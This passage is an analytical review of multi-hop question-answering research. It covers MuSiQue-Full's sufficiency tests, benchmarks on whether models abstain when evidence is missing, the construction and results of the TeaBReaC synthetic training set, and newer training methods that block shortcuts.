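Sabharwal and colleagues also released MuSiQue-Full, which applies contrastive support sufficiency to the new questions. Each question comes with one sufficient context and one in which the answer to a randomly chosen step appears nowhere. This removes substitute paragraphs along with the original, which the HotpotQA version could not do. One of the researchers checked 50 contexts by hand and agreed with the label on 45. A model again gets zero if it mislabels either context. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 F1, and the best model's from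 52.3 to 34.8. Checking for two supporting paragraphs also no longer works as a general rule, since questions need two, three or four.

### Whether newer models notice missing evidence

The closest recent equivalent is a benchmark from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They tested 39 open-weight models on each question twice, with a sufficient context and with a minimally altered version that was insufficient. A model should answer when the context is sufficient and abstain when it isn't. On multi-hop questions, the best model, Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode, made the right decision on both contexts for 63.1% of pairs, and for 55.3% of pairs it also gave the correct answer.

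Most of the models erred by answering too often. Without thinking, Qwen3.6-27B answered 41.3% of the multi-hop questions whose context was insufficient, and abstained on only 4.4% of those it could have answered. With thinking, it answered 79.1% of the questions with insufficient context. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't make a model abstain when evidence is missing, and it may give the model more chances to fill the gap from memory. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the unsupported answers were correct, which suggests the models used stored knowledge, so over-answering is poor evidence that a model cannot connect facts.

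Models can do better when asked directly whether they have enough information. Yun and Kim (2026), in *IterCOMP*, gave GPT-4o the answers to some or all of the steps in MuSiQue questions and asked whether these were enough to answer the question. It rejected 97.8% of the incomplete sets but accepted only 74.0% of the complete ones. The incomplete sets always lacked the answer to the last step, so a model could reject them by noticing that no candidate answer was present, without following the chain.

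Neither study tested the strongest current models. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on a related problem. Its multi-hop questions contain a flaw, such as a false premise, and the models could search for evidence. The best model declined to answer for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions. Xie and colleagues had switched off thinking and did not tell the models that they could decline, so the figure measures the models' default behavior more than their ability.

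Training on contrasting contexts changes this behaviour considerably. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) built four contexts for each question, ranging from no useful evidence to more than enough, and trained a small model to abstain until the evidence sufficed. The model switched from abstaining to answering at the right point for 80.7% of questions. A simpler method trained on the same contexts reached 78.1%, and a model trained only on sufficient contexts never abstained, so most of the gain came from the contrasting data.

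The contexts of answerable and unanswerable examples have to match closely. When Zhang and colleagues took the two kinds of training examples from different sources, models learned to recognise the source instead of evaluating the evidence. The 2020 transformation prevents this shortcut by using near-copies of the same context.

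## TeaBReaC: training on contexts built to block shortcuts

The altered HotpotQA and MuSiQue serve mainly as tests, because they lower the score a model can get without connecting facts. In *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts*, the same four researchers (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) tried to use the idea to train models. They kept real questions from six existing datasets, discarded the original contexts, and had a program write an artificial context for each question. Because the program writes every statement, it can check for shortcuts that someone editing an existing context might miss and leave in. They called the training set TeaBReaC (pronounced "tea break").

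HotpotQA is one of the six datasets. Another, DROP, has questions that require counting and arithmetic over short passages, many of them about American football. Others include questions that people ask of databases. So answering the questions in these datasets often takes more than a chain of look-ups.

### From a question to an artificial context

The program starts from a question decomposition, which breaks a complex question into simple steps. Other researchers had already written decompositions for all six datasets in a standard format called QDMR. For the question "How many touchdowns did Edward throw in the 1st quarter?", the steps are to list Edward's touchdowns, keep those from the first quarter, and count them.

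QDMR steps are written in ordinary English, which a computer can't execute, so a set of rules translates each step into one of 44 operations, such as "select", "filter" and "count". The rules also determine what type of result each step should give, such as a number for "Number of soldiers in USA" or a list of names for "countries surrounding India". This produces a typed program that a computer can run step by step.

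Next, the generator invents the facts. Names are random three-letter codes, numbers run up to a million, and dates fall between 1100 and 2022. For example, one statement might be that ABC is a touchdown by Edward. No model can have learned these facts beforehand, so stored knowledge doesn't help.

The generator then writes a distractor chain, a parallel set of facts about a slightly different question. It might change Edward to Tom and the first quarter to the second. If a step has no name, date or number to swap, it takes a similar step from another question, such as "yards of passing touchdowns" in place of "yards of rushing touchdowns".

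Finally, it runs the program on the facts to compute the answer, and shuffles all the statements together. It rejects the result if the true and distractor chains give the same answer or if the context has more than 25 facts, and it tries up to 200 times to get an acceptable result.

### Edward's touchdowns

In the example, the context contains these facts about Edward and the first quarter:

| Fact | Codes |
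|---|---|
| Touchdowns by Edward | ABC, DXE, FGH, PQR |
| From the first quarter | ABC, DXE, MNF, IOU |

Only ABC and DXE are in both rows, so the answer is 2. The context has three properties that Trivedi and colleagues required of every example:

- **A model cannot ignore earlier answers.** If it skips the first step and counts everything from the first quarter, it gets 4.
- **A model cannot skip a step.** If it lists Edward's touchdowns but doesn't check the quarter, it also gets 4.
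- **A near-identical question has a different answer in the same context.** Tom threw one touchdown in the second quarter, so the question about him has the answer 1.

The first property closely matches part of the MuSiQue condition. The second matters because many of these questions filter lists. If all of Edward's touchdowns came from the first quarter, the filter would remove nothing and a model could skip that step.

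Without the third property, a model could ignore the question and count the codes that appear in two statements, which would give 2. Tom's touchdown adds another repeated code, so this method now gives 3.

The properties don't rule out every shortcut. If the two chains share no codes, a model could list Edward's touchdowns and count those that appear in any other statement. It would connect two facts and get 2 without checking which quarter the question asks about.

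### Balancing the patterns

Trivedi and colleagues define a reasoning pattern as the sequence of operations in a program. Edward's question has the pattern "select, filter, count". A few patterns dominate the source datasets, and the ten most common would have made up 70% of the examples generated directly from those datasets. The generator therefore picks a pattern first and then a question that fits it, which reduces that share to 4%.

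Sometimes it also changes a name in the question, so that one question is about Edward and another is about Tom. This prevents a model from learning that the original name always marks the true chain.

The final training set has 525,000 multi-step questions, which have two to six steps each and follow about 900 patterns. Trivedi and colleagues added 30,000 single-step examples for each of the 44 operations, or about 1.3 million in all.

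### Results in 2022

Trivedi and colleagues trained several language models on TeaBReaC, then fine-tuned them on a target dataset and compared them with the same models fine-tuned without TeaBReaC training. The largest was T5-3B, a Google model with three billion parameters. The table gives its F1 scores on test data. A contrast set contains questions altered slightly so that their correct answers change, which helps identify models that rely on surface cues.

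| Test | Fine-tuning alone | TeaBReaC first |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 82.1 | 86.5 |
| TAT-QA (tables and text from financial reports) | 51.1 | 63.8 |
| IIRC (passages with missing information), supporting sentences supplied | 68.2 | 79.5 |
| IIRC, paragraphs retrieved by a search system | 40.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP contrast set | 61.8 | 66.8 |

After training on TeaBReaC, NT5, a small model that other researchers had already trained on numerical questions, fell from 71.4 to 70.3 on IIRC when given the supporting sentences. Specialised models still scored higher on DROP, at 87.8, and on TAT-QA, at 78.0.

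The gains were largest on long questions. T5-Large, a smaller version of T5, gained about 20 points on DROP questions with four or more steps. These made up about a quarter of the development set, so they account for about 5 of the 5.3 points the model gained overall. TeaBReaC evidently made little difference to the model's scores on shorter questions. The step counts are estimates, because Trivedi and colleagues used another model to predict how each question breaks down into steps.

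They also measured how much each part of the training data contributed, using T5-Large and two contrast sets for DROP. Single-step examples alone added 0.5 to 2.3 points. Unbalanced multi-step examples added another 2.7 to 3.5, and balancing the patterns added a further 1.7 to 2.8.

### Did blocking shortcuts cause the gains?

These ablations don't test the main idea behind TeaBReaC. They vary the kinds of examples and their balance, but every version with multi-step examples used contexts with all three properties. To test the properties, a researcher would train a second model on the same questions and patterns, but with contexts in which shortcuts work. For Edward's question, such a context might list only his first-quarter touchdowns. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the gains come only from practice at counting, filtering and comparing.

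The improvement on long questions fits either explanation. Long questions give a model more steps to skip, but they are also rare in DROP, so a model trained only on DROP gets little practice with them.

A slightly more informative comparison is with PReasM, a T5-Large model trained on a different synthetic dataset with 13 hand-written reasoning patterns. T5-Large trained on TeaBReaC scored 7 points higher than PReasM on TAT-QA and about 1 point higher on DROP, but slightly lower on IIRC with the supporting sentences. TeaBReaC therefore offers more than generic practice on synthetic questions. But the two datasets differ in their questions and range of patterns as well as their contexts, so the advantage may not come from blocking shortcuts.

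The DROP contrast set also partly tests whether TeaBReaC mainly discourages shortcuts. If it does, we would expect larger gains there than on ordinary DROP questions. All six models did gain more on the contrast set, but only by 0.3 to 4.2 points (0.6 for T5-3B). They also had more room to improve there. T5-3B gained about a quarter of the points it had been missing on ordinary DROP, but only about an eighth on the contrast set. This looks more like general improvement than a specific reduction in shortcuts.

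The best evidence that the models learned to follow the steps is their performance on TeaBReaC itself. They scored 84 to 89 F1 on multi-step questions they hadn't trained on, in contexts where skipping a step usually gives a wrong answer. But they then trained on DROP and other real datasets, where shortcuts often work, and they may have learned to use them again.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check how the trained models reason, because the models output only an answer. They expected smaller gains on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts in simpler ways, and reported no results on either. The paper and its appendices give no DiRe score for TeaBReaC or the models trained on it. It is therefore unknown whether this training reduced the disconnected reasoning that the same researchers had measured on HotpotQA two years earlier.

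Running the DiRe probe on TeaBReaC would take some care, because removing facts can change a count. Suppose a tester removes the statements that Edward threw ABC and DXE. Two of his touchdowns remain, so a model that ignores the quarter would answer 2, which happens to be the correct answer to the original question.

### Invented facts and false chains in a newer test

Researchers now use invented facts and distractor chains to test models as well as to train them. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) applied both to MuSiQue questions. They had a language model replace each answer in the chain with a fictional one and rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match. The model then wrote several false chains, each departing from the true chain at a different step, with four for a four-step question.

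Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an exactly correct answer to 59.1% of the questions when it had the real supporting paragraphs. Fictional facts lowered its score by 8.2 points, and false chains lowered it by another 3.1, to 47.7%. Google has since released newer models, which may score differently.

The size of the second drop is uncertain because the paper's tables list two scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full test, 47.74 and 44.27. The lower score matches the average of the paper's separate results for two-, three- and four-step questions, weighted by the number of each in MuSiQue's development set. If 44.27 is correct, the false chains lower the score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1.

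The larger drop from fictional facts may have causes other than a failure to connect facts. CRiT-QA attaches fictional facts to the real people and places named in the question, so the context may contradict what a model has learned. Errors in the rewritten paragraphs could also explain some of the drop.

### Newer training methods

TeaBReaC used question decompositions to create contexts, while *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used them to create answers for training. The method started with models that could answer single-step questions fairly well. For each MuSiQue question, a model answered the steps in order, putting each answer into the next step. The model was then trained to give the final answer from the original question, without seeing the steps.

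For example, a question might ask when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The model first finds that George III issued it, then that he died in 1820, and "1820" becomes the training answer for the full question. This method requires a decomposition of the question but no human-written answer.

After three rounds, the models scored 11 to 17 points higher than models trained on their own direct answers to the full questions. They improved even though many of the training answers were wrong. In the first round, only 45% of the smallest model's answers and 65% of the largest model's were correct.

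The method doesn't ensure that a model connects facts after training. The method produces answers by working through the steps, but the trained model is given the ordinary MuSiQue context and can learn any way of reaching the same answer, including a shortcut. Shin and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't test for disconnected reasoning.

Their other experiments support TeaBReaC's emphasis on a wide range of patterns. In one, models learned each of a set of text-processing commands separately, then trained on combinations of some of them. The models got 88% of new combinations right when all the commands had appeared in the training combinations, but only 46% when none had.

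In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), Kabra, Yin and colleagues tested whether artificial training data helps on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where TeaBReaC's creators had expected smaller gains. Their data included questions about the friends and relatives of fictional people, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own reasoning and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. This improved scores on both datasets and three others for models with roughly 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The models' written reasoning also contained correct intermediate answers more often, which is more direct evidence that they learned the steps than higher final scores are.

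The training method mattered a great deal. The table shows F1 on HotpotQA after two methods of training on the same kind of arithmetic problems. One was supervised training, which TeaBReaC also used. It teaches a model to reproduce given outputs, which were worked solutions for the arithmetic problems.

| Model | No extra training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
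| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

This doesn't mean that TeaBReaC's method was a mistake, because its models later trained on the target dataset and these models did not. But the arithmetic problems contained no distractor facts, so a model can get better at multi-hop questions without practice at avoiding false chains. Arithmetic problems in which every number matters may offer few shortcuts anyway. Training on real multi-hop questions still gave better results than training on any of the synthetic data.

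Learning the expected answer format can also make training look more effective than it is. When Kabra and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B only for putting its answer in the right format, its HotpotQA score rose from 2 to 43 F1. The same reward had little effect on the Qwen3 models' scores, so better formatting can't explain most of their improvement.

Researchers also disagree about how much multi-step data to use. *ToolForge* (2025) trained models to search for information and, with 4,250 examples in total, got the best results from nine single-step examples for every multi-step one. In TeaBReaC's ablations, however, most of the gain came from the multi-step examples.

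Newer training data still includes distractor chains. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a language model wrote passages that resemble part of the true chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer from a single piece of evidence.

The closest thing to the ablation missing from TeaBReaC comes from research on web search. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated search questions with six protections against shortcuts, such as choosing obscure subjects and replacing exact names and dates with vaguer descriptions. They then removed the protections in stages and trained a four-billion-parameter model on each version. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the model scored 61.9 with all six protections, 58.1 with three and 54.9 with none.

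Part of this 7-point difference probably comes from longer searches. With all the protections, a successful search took 92 retrieval calls on average, compared with 31 without them, so the model had longer examples to learn from. In a separate experiment with other groups' data, raising the average from 30 calls to 100 improved the BrowseComp score by 5 points. Deng and colleagues' data still led other data with the same average of 100 calls by about 3 points, 63.9 to 60.7.

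That lead suggests that blocking shortcuts has a training benefit beyond that of longer examples, although the two sets of questions also differed in other ways and each score comes from a single run. Search agents must also find their own evidence, whereas TeaBReaC supplies it, so the effect could be larger or smaller for models that read a given context.
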